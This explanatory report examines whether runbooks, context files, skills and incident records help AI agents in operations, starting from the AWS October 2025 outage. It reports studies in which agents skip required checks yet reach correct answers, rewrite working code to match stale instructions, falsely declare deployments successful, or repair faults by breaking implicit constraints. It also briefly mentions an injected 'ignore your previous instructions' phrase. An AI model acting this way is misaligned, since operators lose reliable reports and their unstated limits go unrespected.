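From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in the region got an empty answer. The deletion had also left the automation in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so it could not repair the record as it normally would. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and had restored all of the records by 2:25 a.m.

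AWS calls the interaction between the Enactors unlikely. Gergely is less sure in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, because he thinks engineers could easily have foreseen one Enactor getting far ahead of another. He asks whether it had happened before. AWS doesn't explain why the first Enactor was so slow.

### Three hours without a procedure

DynamoDB was working again at 2:25 a.m., but customers still couldn't start new virtual machines. AWS tracks the physical servers that run them with a system called the DropletWorkflow Manager. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that it must renew by checking the server every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring since 11:48 p.m. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS couldn't place a new one on a server whose lease had expired.

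When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases on a huge number of servers at once. The attempts timed out before it could finish them, and it queued more. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

As a hypothetical example, suppose 12,000 servers need a lease, the manager can handle 500 attempts a minute, and an attempt expires after ten minutes. The manager completes 5,000 leases in the first ten minutes, and the other 7,000 attempts expire. Those 7,000 servers each get a new attempt at the back of the queue. If the manager still has to work through the expired attempts first, it spends 14 minutes on them. The new attempts expire in that time too, so the manager works at full speed without completing any more leases.

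AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. The engineers worked carefully to avoid causing further damage, and they tried several measures that AWS doesn't name. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. Restarting a machine emptied its queue, so it could work on attempts that hadn't expired. In the invented example, this would remove the 7,000 expired attempts. If the servers then came back 4,000 at a time, each group would take eight minutes and finish within the limit. By 5:28 the manager had leases on all the servers in the region.

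Limiting work and restarting machines are among the most ordinary tasks in operations, and a runbook could have listed both, but it could not have given the engineers a reason to believe that they were right this time. The engineers had to work out that the manager was busy with useless work rather than broken, decide which machines to restart and how quickly, and accept that some customer requests would be refused in the meantime. They took almost two hours to reach that point and a little over one more to finish.

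The backlog then caused a third problem. New virtual machines started without working network connections because the system that sets up those connections had fallen behind. Automatic health checks tested the new machines too early, and some machines failed. The checks repeatedly removed healthy equipment from service and put it back when the next check succeeded. This overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failovers, which removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 p.m., although it didn't finish repairing some customers' data warehouses until the next morning.

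### Recurring faults and new ones

In Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage*, Hochstein argues that nobody should have been surprised that AWS was surprised. Companies add automation to deal with failures they know about. This usually works, but it makes the system more complicated and harder to understand, which creates new ways to fail. These new failures are rarer than the ones the automation prevents, but can be much worse. His example is the health checks, which were meant to remove broken machines but removed sound ones. AWS responded by limiting how much capacity the checks can remove. Hochstein considers this reasonable but points out that it is more automation.

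He predicts that the next large AWS outage will look very different from this one. He is probably right, but that isn't evidence against codification. Automation removes the common faults first, so we would expect a company that is good at it to have a history full of surprises. Google reached much the same view of its own systems, and *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on preventing major outages in which no single component fails.

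Microsoft's figures are consistent with this. In four months, engineers used one guide for 184 incidents, and six guides for more than 100 each. If the most-used guide saved only ten minutes each time, it saved about 30 hours of work. Engineers opened 3,048 guides for medium-severity incidents and 1,893 for high-severity ones, but only 30 for outages, the most severe class. Outages are rare, which explains some of the difference, but Shetty and colleagues suggest that outages may also need deeper analysis. Before the lease manager collapsed in October 2025, a guide to that failure would have been one of a vast number of guides to failures that had never happened.

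The outage was only partly new, though. The race between the Enactors was a standard kind of bug, in which a program acts on a check that has gone out of date. Engineers have also seen retries overwhelm many other systems. Someone who had read a lot of postmortems, or a model trained on them, might have recognised both patterns without a runbook for either. So even though AWS's written procedures eventually didn't cover what to do next, the outage doesn't show that only a person could have continued.

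A new fault can also become a recurring one. AWS is building tests that exercise the lease manager's recovery, so the solution its engineers improvised that night is becoming part of the company's code. Hochstein worries that companies invest in this kind of repair and neglect to prepare for the next surprise. He wants them to give engineers plenty of manual controls and build up the expertise to use them. Google warns that this expertise can fade when automation takes over the daily work. AWS already had a way to turn off the automatic failover, but its engineers didn't use it until nearly three hours after monitoring detected the failing health checks at 6:52 a.m.

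## Do written instructions make agents better at the work?

Unlike the script for the email queue, an agent can read the runbook and look at the emails, so it might combine a script's speed with some of the judgement of a person following the runbook. Since 2025, researchers have run many controlled tests of whether written instructions make agents better at their tasks. The instructions raised success rates by about half in some tests, but in others they raised costs and had no measurable effect on success.

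### How written knowledge reaches an agent

A language model begins a task with what it learned in training and whatever text the software around it supplies. That software, called the harness, also runs the agent's commands. Suppose a team has written down that a load test uses the staging volume for one weekend each quarter. That sentence can reach an agent in three ways.

A team can write down something it knows in a context file such as AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The agent then always has that information, even for an unrelated task such as fixing a typo on the login page. But a team knows hundreds of such things, and a file that holds them all gets long.

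A skill takes up less room because, as *SkillBuffBench* (2026) explains, the harness shows the model a short description of each installed skill and loads the full instructions only when the model requests the skill. If the sentence is in a skill described as "Deleting storage volumes", an agent told to cut the hosting bill must first identify that skill as relevant.

With retrieval, the agent or the harness searches a large collection of documents and adds the best matches to what the model reads. Keyword search looks for documents that contain the words in the query. Semantic search turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, so a search for "remove disk" can find a page about deleting volumes. An agent that doesn't know the load test exists may never run a search that finds it.

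### Context files for coding agents

More than 60,000 open-source repositories contain a context file, and the makers of coding agents recommend them. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) tested whether the files help. They gave four agents 438 programming tasks from real projects and checked the resulting code with automatic tests. Three hundred of the tasks came from 11 popular Python projects without context files, so each agent wrote one using the command its maker recommends. The other 138 came from 12 less-known projects whose developers had added their own files. The agents tried those 138 tasks with no file, with a file they had generated, and with the developers' file.

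The generated files lowered the success rate by about half a point on the popular projects and two points on the others. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the success rate was significantly higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones. The generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

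The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the generated files included an overview of the project, but agents took about as many steps to reach a file relevant to the task with an overview as without one. The overviews mostly repeated the project's existing documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average.

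This experiment could detect only some kinds of benefit. An agent can annoy the team by installing packages with the wrong tool and still write code that passes the tests. For the less-known projects, the researchers also had a model turn each change into a precise task description, so that tests could check the result fairly. These descriptions probably filled some of the gaps that local knowledge would otherwise have filled.

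*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026), a smaller study, compared ways of delivering the same kind of knowledge. It tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 17 tasks from three Python projects, though Claude Code did only 15 of them to save money. The agents worked with no context file, with the file always loaded, or with a set of wiki pages they could open when they wanted. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each condition, for 288 usable runs.

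| Agent | No file | File always loaded | Wiki pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| Codex | 59% | 57% | 53% |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce, but the study was so small that it would have detected a true 30-point difference only 57% of the time. For two of the three projects, the wiki was also at least ten times as long as the context file, so the last column reflects differences in content as well as delivery method.

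In several of the near misses Khatri examined, the agent understood the project but made a mistake in design or wiring. One task required the software to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a lack of skill, not of project knowledge. That is debatable, because the line "we renew tokens before they expire" might have prevented the mistake, if anyone had thought to write it. Khatri leaves open whether instructions written for a particular task would help.

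A warning about slow tests did seem to change what an agent did. A project's context file noted that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file always loaded, and 1.7 times with the wiki. It finished about a quarter sooner with either one than without the file. This result comes from a handful of tasks and isn't statistically significant, but it is plausible, since an agent without the warning has to start the tests to find out how slow they are.

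### Meta's reply

Meta, whose agents wrote 59 context files for one data pipeline, argues that findings like these don't apply to private systems. It says that models were trained on public projects such as Django, so a context file about them is redundant, but that no model was trained on its pipeline.

The objection is reasonable for the popular projects, but it doesn't explain the results from the 12 less-known ones. Gloaguen and colleagues also compared changes made before and after each model's training data ended, and found no consistent difference in success. But the less-known projects were also public, written mainly in Python, and usually documented. The gain after the researchers deleted the documentation suggests that Meta is right about code with little documentation. Jarmak's review of the field, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), treats the idea that results from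 one public repository apply to a large company's code as an assumption to test.

In Meta's preliminary trials on only six tasks, agents with the context files used about 40% fewer tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command). Meta doesn't report how often the agents got the tasks right, with or without the files. This is a serious omission, because the original complaint was that agents wrote subtly wrong code, and an agent that stops looking too early also makes fewer tool calls. Meta also says that getting guidance on complex changes now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and asking engineers, but it doesn't explain how it measured this.

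Despite their dispute, both sides favor limiting the instructions an agent reads. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what the existing documentation lacks. Meta's files are short, name the three to five files that matter for a job, and load only when relevant.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Skills have produced much larger gains. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task had automatic tests and a set of human-curated skills. Every combination did better with the skills, and the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%.

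For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skills, and a fresh session then attempted the task with them.

| Agent | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

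Curated skills therefore added 18 to 25 points, while the agents' own skills cost them 8 to 12.

In one task, agents had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The curated skill named the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the function that fits it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The models had almost certainly seen this distribution in training, but they needed to be told that it was the right one here. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this is typical. In 65.7% of the cases they classified, a skill worked by giving the agent a stable procedure to follow, and in only 4.5% by supplying explicit knowledge.

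The poor results of the self-written skills are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues examined a dozen runs closely and found that in ten of them the agent never opened the skills. In another case, writing the skill used up the session before the agent had produced an answer. When agents did use their own skills, they sometimes repeated a mistake with more confidence. One skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a script that converted the units, and the agent ran the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the mistake was more understandable than it looked.)

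The figures don't rule out models writing good instructions. GPT-4o wrote a useful guide to tutoring when Cho's team showed it hundreds of expert replies. The agents in SkillsBench had only the task and its files, and writing a skill gave them no new expertise.

Most teams would probably see smaller gains from curated skills than SkillsBench reports. Its reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the best quarter by quality. The average gain of 16.6 points therefore applies to good skills on tasks that call for them, whereas the ETH team used ordinary bug fixes and new features. Even in SkillsBench, software engineering tasks gained only 11.6 points, compared with 28.8 for natural science.

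Skill documents raised scores by about 20 points on tasks where they were short or medium-length, but by only 0.7 points on the five tasks where they were longest. Tasks with four or more skills improved about half as much as tasks with two or three. These comparisons are between different tasks, so length may not be the only reason. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills made agents perform worse, often because a skill prescribed an elaborate method without stating when a simple one would do. The instruction "Drain an unhealthy cell" has the same fault if it omits the condition about capacity.

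### Finding the right skill

SkillsBench makes a few relevant skills available to the agent. In April 2026, Liu, Ji and colleagues criticised this as unrealistic in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They also objected that some skills nearly gave away the answer. For a task about counting flood days, three skills together supplied the function to call, the address of the data and the code to do the counting.

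They took 84 of the tasks and made the conditions gradually harder, using a collection of about 34,000 real skills from public repositories. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The curated skills, to load if it chose | 51.2% |
| The curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
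| A search of the collection, with the curated skills in it | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection, without the curated skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Much of the loss occurred before the agent read any instructions. When Claude could choose which of the curated skills to load, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. With irrelevant skills mixed in, that fell to 31%. The agent had to judge each skill by its name and description, and Liu and colleagues conclude that these often don't give enough information to tell whether a skill is worth loading.

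Having to search for the skills reduced their benefit more. The best method let the agent run several searches, by keyword and by meaning, and revise them after seeing the results. Its top five results included 65.5% of the right skills, compared with 26.6% when the agent could search only by keyword. When the collection didn't include the curated skills, two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with the skills they found than with none at all, probably because they followed advice that didn't fit the task.

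Microsoft's engineers have the same trouble when they search hundreds of troubleshooting guides during an incident. But an engineer who has worked on a service for years often remembers that a guide exists and roughly what it says. An agent starting a new session has only the list of descriptions or a search box.

Loading a skill doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either. *Skill-Use* (2026) scores agents on whether they call up the right skill, follow its procedure and avoid the operations it forbids. The best of eight models, tested in two harnesses, scored 0.613 out of 1.

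### Following a company procedure

The closest equivalent to a runbook in these experiments is the standard operating procedure, which companies use for work such as classifying dangerous goods or registering patients. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) contains more than 1,800 tasks built around such procedures in ten industries. A language model drafted the procedures, people checked them, and the team then added irrelevant detail and ambiguity to some to imitate real documents. Two common agent designs completed 27% and 48% of the tasks. When the agents had many more tools than they needed, they called a wrong one almost every time.

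Nandi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a real procedure from a university clinic. It has staff verify a patient's insurance in two separate steps without explaining how to verify it or why to do so twice, though people who work there presumably know.

Newer results are much better and depend heavily on how the procedures are worded. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) used an enlarged version of the benchmark. The model DeepSeek V3.2 completed 61% of the tasks with the original procedures and 83% with more precise rewrites. Adding words like MUST and SHOULD had almost no effect by itself. The useful changes were naming the exact tool for each step, giving numerical thresholds, and stating what to do in unusual cases. Much of the original difficulty therefore came from missing relational knowledge, in Collins's sense, which someone could write down once they noticed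 the gap.

Some of the correct answers, though, came from agents that had not followed the procedure. In one set of tasks, the agent had to run a series of checks on a business before approving it. Depending on the model, 31% to 49% of correct answers came from runs that skipped those checks. An agent handling the email queue could likewise add a worker without opening the provider's status page. It would usually be right, and its success rate would look fine until the provider had an outage.

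To prevent this, Schabert and Peters gave agents one step at a time and released the next only after the agent had reported on the last. Across 15,475 runs with four models, the share of runs in which an agent reached the correct answer without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.3% or less. The weakest model became more accurate, but the three stronger ones lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy. They could no longer look ahead or work around a mistake in the procedure, which is what Visser wants engineers to do with a runbook.

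### When the instructions are out of date

An on-call engineer skips runbook steps they know are wrong. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested whether agents do the same. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code followed one convention and the context file prescribed another. For example, the code recorded messages with a logging tool, but the file still prescribed the older print command. Two agents, running the recent models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

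The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code followed the file less than half of the time, however, when choosing how to store amounts of money.

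Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The harness presents a context file as instructions, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. As a result, an outdated sentence in the context file takes priority over the code it once described.

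The researchers then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling agents to follow the code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. This is a simple fix for coding conventions, but every file in the experiment was deliberately outdated. If a team has just adopted a new rule and hasn't yet changed the old code, the same sentence would make agents copy the old code. In operations, the current state may be the fault. If an agent finds a port open that the runbook requires to be closed, it shouldn't conclude that the team now prefers it open.

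Outdated files are common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them. Meta has automated jobs that check its files every few weeks, and warns that outdated context is worse than no context.

### What reconciles the results

Instructions may help when they tell the model something it can't work out for itself and are short, current and in front of the agent when it needs them, which would explain most of the disagreement. The warning about the 20-minute tests met all of these conditions. Project overviews told agents what they could easily find themselves, and most of the self-written skills went unread. Jiang and Huang's result means that the things a model can't work out must include which of several familiar methods suits a particular job. This explanation may need revising, because it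 was made to fit existing results and none of these experiments varied all the conditions together.

The explanation implies that a team should write down that the staging volume has held a customer's data since March and that the last test restore took nine hours, but needn't explain what a staging system is. The best place for such facts is probably wherever the agent must look before deleting anything, such as the deletion tool's output, because a skill would work only if the agent remembered to open it.

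Nearly all these experiments used coding or office tasks, so they are indirect evidence about live operations. The agents worked on isolated copies, with tests or known answers to judge the result, and nobody else was changing the system while they worked. Another of Liu and colleagues' experiments comes closest to operations, with 89 command-line tasks that include system administration. Claude's pass rate rose from 57.7% without skills to 61.4% with skills it found by searching, and to 65.5% when it first made a trial attempt at each task and then rewrote the skills based on that attempt. A trial attempt is harmless on a disposable test machine, but an agent can't make one when the task is to delete a live storage volume.

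## Can agents recover the missing knowledge from records and experience?

An agent that can't practise can still learn from past events. Engineers leave records of their work in chat channels, tickets and command histories, and an agent can keep notes on its own repairs. Several teams have turned such material into knowledge that agents can use, most successfully for recurring faults.

### Reconstructing what engineers did

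Google's IRM-Analyzer reads the chat messages, notes and commands from an incident and arranges them into a single timeline. According to Google, the timeline covers the actions engineers took, the tools they used and the explanations they considered. For the slow checkout page, it would show the alert, the announced restart and the command that paused the reporting job. An interviewer using the critical decision method has to piece this sequence together by hand.

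Google uses these timelines to teach its agents and to test them. For a test, it needs to know the right repair for each past incident, and it grades its answers by quality:

- *Bronze* answers come from programs that apply rules of thumb.
- *Silver* answers also come from programs, but Google has compared them with gold ones to measure how far it can trust them.
- *Gold* answers are those that human experts have verified.

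The grades matter because errors in the answer key distort an agent's score. Suppose one bronze answer in ten is wrong. An agent that always chose the right repair would score only 90%, while an agent that made the same mistakes as the labelling program would score 100%. Google therefore keeps sending a varied sample of incidents to experts and uses their answers to correct its estimates.

Labelling incidents is tedious, so Google asks engineers to do it when they declare an incident mitigated, while they still have it in mind. The system lists the repairs it has detected, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects them. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A language model grades their reasoning, and ordinary code checks that the final repair exactly matches the reference answer. For example, an agent that proposes a rollback must also name the right program and version.

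AI Operator, Google's first responder to production alerts, draws on this material. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts investigated similar incidents. It then picks a repair, waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. An engineer must approve repairs that involve critical operations, but AI Operator handles minor incidents on its own. If it can't find the cause, it hands the incident and its findings to a person. It has run on thousands of incidents, but Google doesn't give its success rate.

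Google reports time savings from two tools that help engineers without acting for them. One uses logs, playbooks and similar past incidents to suggest a likely cause and steps for checking it. In an A/B test, it cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%. The other assembles a dashboard for each investigation, and Google credits it with a cut of roughly 44% on the incidents it supports.

The 10% is better evidence because Google describes no such comparison for the dashboards. Product teams have built more than a hundred specialised checks for the dashboards to run, so somebody presumably already understood the supported incidents fairly well. Much of the 44% may therefore come from knowledge that engineers deliberately built into these checks, rather than knowledge recovered from old records.

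### An operator that writes its own playbooks

The Self-Defining Operator (SDO) is an agent that learns from the incidents it handles. Li and colleagues at the University of Washington say that other current agents discard what they learned after each incident, and compare them to an on-call engineer newly hired for each one. SDO stores what it learns as text files and programs in the application's own repository, where engineers can read and correct them.

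A person first describes in plain language what counts as healthy for the application. One agent gets the application running and writes an architecture summary, a short description of its services and how they depend on one another. A second agent turns the person's description into automatic health checks. From then on, an ordinary program runs the checks and calls a language model only when a check keeps failing.

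Li and colleagues illustrate the learning with a missing ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object that holds a program's settings. If a service needs a ConfigMap that doesn't exist, it may crash each time it starts. The first time this happens, the health checks fail and SDO has no playbook for the fault, so the agent has to work it out:

1. It reads the architecture summary, suspects the configuration, and writes a short script that lists the ConfigMaps the failing service refers to and reports any that don't exist.
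2. The script finds the missing one. The agent corrects the application's source files, redeploys the application, and keeps working until every health check passes.
3. It then reflects on the incident while the details are still in its context. It writes a playbook on how to confirm this fault and repair it, with placeholders instead of the names of particular services, and attaches the script.
4. It also writes a detector, a small program that looks for the same fault in every service.

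In outline, the detector does this:

```
for each service:
    for each ConfigMap the service refers to:
        if that ConfigMap does not exist:
            suggest the "missing ConfigMap" playbook for this service
```

The next time a ConfigMap goes missing, perhaps for a different service, the detector identifies both the service and the missing object. The agent still confirms that the object is missing before it repairs anything. Detectors run without a language model, so SDO can watch for known faults continuously without paying for model calls.

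Detectors sometimes need correcting. For example, a missing ConfigMap isn't a fault if a programmer has marked it as optional. If the detector fires anyway, the agent investigates but applies no playbook, and SDO logs a false alarm. When the agent next reflects, it can read the log and narrow the detector. SDO never deletes a playbook for lack of use. Li and colleagues reason that a playbook needed only once a year may cover a fault that an agent couldn't work out from first principles.

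### Faster, but no more often right

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark on which Li and colleagues based their tests. The benchmark has 90 problems, each of which breaks something in a running application while simulated users keep sending requests. The agent can read metrics and logs and run commands. It has to name the cause and get the application working again. A language model grades the named cause with a nine-question checklist, and programs check directly whether the application works.

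Li and colleagues generated variants of these faults, combined them into a sequence of 200 incidents, and gave the same sequence to Claude Code with four kinds of memory. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout.

| Memory | Found the cause | Repaired the fault | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Records of past incidents, found by similarity search | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
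| Records of past incidents, chosen by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| SDO's playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

Giving an agent the archive of old incidents may not help it. Both agents in the middle rows had a full record of their previous work, and both did worse than an agent with no memory. The similarity search often returned incidents with the same symptoms but a different cause. The agent that chose its own records tended to settle on the first one that looked relevant and keep pursuing that explanation after the evidence contradicted it. SDO had the same kind of experience but had reduced it to procedures and tests for when each one applies.

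To measure speed on recurring faults, Li and colleagues let SDO learn from 50 incidents, froze its memory, and gave it 30 more with the same kinds of fault in different places. Its median repair took 282 seconds, 52% less than the 584 seconds for an agent without memory. Experience did not appear to make SDO more reliable, since it found the cause and repaired the fault in 60% of these incidents and the other agent did so in 63%, a difference of one incident.

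Li and colleagues injected faults into only four applications, though they describe the 52% as a result across 11. They used all 11 to test whether SDO could get an application running from its source code. The architecture summary cut the time this took by up to 47.5%. Without a separate agent to judge health, the deploying agent declared success every time, but only four of the 11 applications worked. Adding the health-judging agent got all 11 working but more than doubled the time.

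How SDO defines health also limits what it can learn. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) admit in *The Long Game*, a blog post about an earlier version, that SDO occasionally repaired a failure by breaking an implicit constraint. Their example is relaxing a limit on a program's resources instead of fixing its memory leak. Every health check might then pass, and the current version could write the shortcut into a playbook and repeat it. Turning off authentication, even briefly, would be worse because undoing the change doesn't recover leaked data. The team is exploring whether agents can write such constraints as tests, but Li and colleagues conclude that the constraints "cannot be exhaustively recovered from code".

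### Faults with no precedent

SDO's memory didn't help with new kinds of fault, but it did little harm. In 30 incidents unrelated to anything it had seen, SDO found the cause and repaired the fault 56.7% of the time, the same rate as the agent without memory, and took about as long. SDO's detectors suggested an irrelevant playbook in nine of the incidents, but the agent inspected and discarded it each time. The main drawback was that the median incident used 17.7% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

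Unfamiliar faults can be much harder for agents to diagnose and repair. Clark and colleagues took 34 of SREGym's 90 problems from older benchmarks, based 43 on similar failures, and added 13 of kinds that the older benchmarks lacked. The best agent overall, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, found the cause and repaired the fault in 60.7% of runs across all 90 problems, but in only 28.2% of runs on the 13 new ones. Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 15.4% of runs on the new problems.

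In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data. The two agents whose runs the researchers examined blamed the application every time, and neither proposed checking the disk. Other problems involved overloads that sustain themselves through retries, much like the collapse of AWS's lease manager in October 2025. The agents could usually find the setting that triggered the overload, but none identified both conditions that kept it going.

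The exact percentages for the new problems are unreliable. Each agent had only 39 runs, and Claude Code's score rose to 48.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, which should have made the task harder. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Agents get no credit in SREGym for stopping to ask a person, so their scores don't measure how well they recognise problems they can't solve.

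Scores are lower on Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, which has 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 services and tests only whether a model can find the cause. The best models were right 25% of the time, and models named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal sells an operations agent, so it has an interest in showing that general-purpose models aren't enough, but it built the benchmark with researchers at Columbia and Cornell Tech.

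An agent can also repair a fault it has misunderstood. When the agents in SREGym got the cause wrong, they still got the application working in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some applied a repair that often suits the symptoms, and others kept trying until something worked. This is fine during an outage, but an agent that learns from its successes may store the repair with the wrong explanation and reuse it where it doesn't apply.

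### Looking for gaps in the runbook

A team at Amazon Web Services used agents to improve a runbook that its engineers had written. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a 17-week trial with eight on-call engineers who look after an online data-reporting service. The team received 232 tickets in that time, 203 from automatic alarms and 29 from customers.

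In the first eight weeks, an agent searched the runbook and the logs for each new ticket and posted an assessment, usually within a minute. In the other nine weeks, a second agent also ran a gap audit after engineers closed the ticket. It compared the first agent's assessment with what the engineers had done, treated any difference as a possible gap in the runbook, and suggested an edit. For example, if the first agent recommended rerunning a failed job but the engineers had to ask another team for access first, the audit would suggest adding that step. An engineer would then decide whether to accept the edit.

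The trial had no control group, and the weekly totals don't show that the audit helped.

| | Weeks without the audit | Weeks with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Average time to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
| Changes to the runbook | 28 | 21 |
| Words added to the runbook | about 14,300 | about 6,000 |

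D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend in the time to resolve tickets. Alarm tickets were resolved faster in the later weeks of the first phase, but resolution times did not improve steadily in the second. Engineers also made fewer changes to the runbook with the audit than without it, although they had twice as many tickets to learn from. They may have been too busy, or may already have filled the obvious gaps. The runbook's specificity score, which measures how distinctive the words on each page are, fell slightly, though D'Antonio and Xie doubt that it captures vagueness well.

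The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it. Individual cases are more informative than the averages. In one incident, the cause was a rogue internal library that no runbook page covered, and the agent offered a loosely related page about dependency problems. The engineer on call solved it by what D'Antonio and Xie call "intuition", then wrote the missing page because the agent had nothing to base one on. In another case, the agent suggested checking a log file that didn't exist for this service, and a reviewer caught the mistake. D'Antonio and Xie advise keeping an agent away from its own earlier suggestions, since rereading a wrong one can lead it to a bad solution. Their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now an old model, and a current one might well have diagnosed the library problem.

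### Practice with a score

When agents wrote skills for SkillsBench without practice, the skills lowered their pass rates. Agents do much better when they can test a skill and see the score. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent develop skills for 83 of the benchmark's tasks. It read the records of attempts made with the current skill, worked out why they had failed, and wrote one or two revised versions to test. A separate reviewer rejected revisions that made no substantive change or that agents never loaded. The agent could write up to four versions of each skill before choosing one. It had also used the same procedure to revise its own instructions for improving skills, which added almost five points to the final result.

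With the optimised skills, agents running GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of their attempts, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills and 45.5% with no skills. Practice also produced knowledge that the human authors had lacked or left out. On tasks that agents had never solved, either alone or with a human-written skill, the optimised skills raised the pass rate to 30.5%.

Human-written skills still did better than the optimised ones in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Agents could solve some tasks only with a human-written skill, which let them succeed at least 40% of the time. The optimised skills reached just 29.2% on those tasks. The people who wrote the skills had evidently included knowledge that the agents didn't discover in a few rounds of practice.

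All this required an automatic verifier to score every attempt, and Tao and colleagues limit their method to fields where such scores are reliable. In operations, a program can check whether an application is working again, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether a repair delayed the bank file, broke a promise to another team or destroyed data that the lawyers wanted.

Each attempt also needs a system that is safe to break. For SDO, Li and colleagues are exploring an agent that deliberately introduces faults, so that SDO can practise before it handles real ones. Because that agent can undo the faults it introduces, the right answer is available without extra work. But SDO would practise only on the kinds of fault that the other agent came up with.

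### What the records leave out

Even ordinary incident records can leave out how engineers fixed the problem. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses public incident reports from five large cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub, to test whether models can predict causes and repairs. Tran and colleagues discarded many reports that stated only that engineers had resolved the issue. Of the 950 they kept, 118 still don't include what engineers did to stop the problem. When models had to predict the repair from the symptoms, they tended to suggest generic actions, because the right repair depends on the particular system. Companies' internal records are usually fuller than their public reports, but some of what experienced engineers do is never recorded.

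An engineer who decides not to delete a storage volume may just close a browser tab, leaving no record of the decision. Suppose a team considers deleting 100 volumes over two years. It deletes 80 without trouble and keeps the other 20 because somebody has a doubt about them. The records show 80 deletions and no failures, so an agent could reasonably conclude that deleting volumes is safe. The engineers' judgement mattered for the 20 volumes they kept, but an agent reading the records wouldn't learn that anyone had considered deleting them.

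Reasons often go unrecorded too, such as why the engineer with the slow checkout page never ran the restart she had announced. A model could guess, and might be right if it had read last year's postmortem about the emptied cache, but someone reading the timeline couldn't tell whether the guess was her actual reason. Google's prompt at the end of an incident would be a natural place to ask her. As Google describes it, however, the prompt covers only the repairs she made, so it would miss why she decided against the restart.

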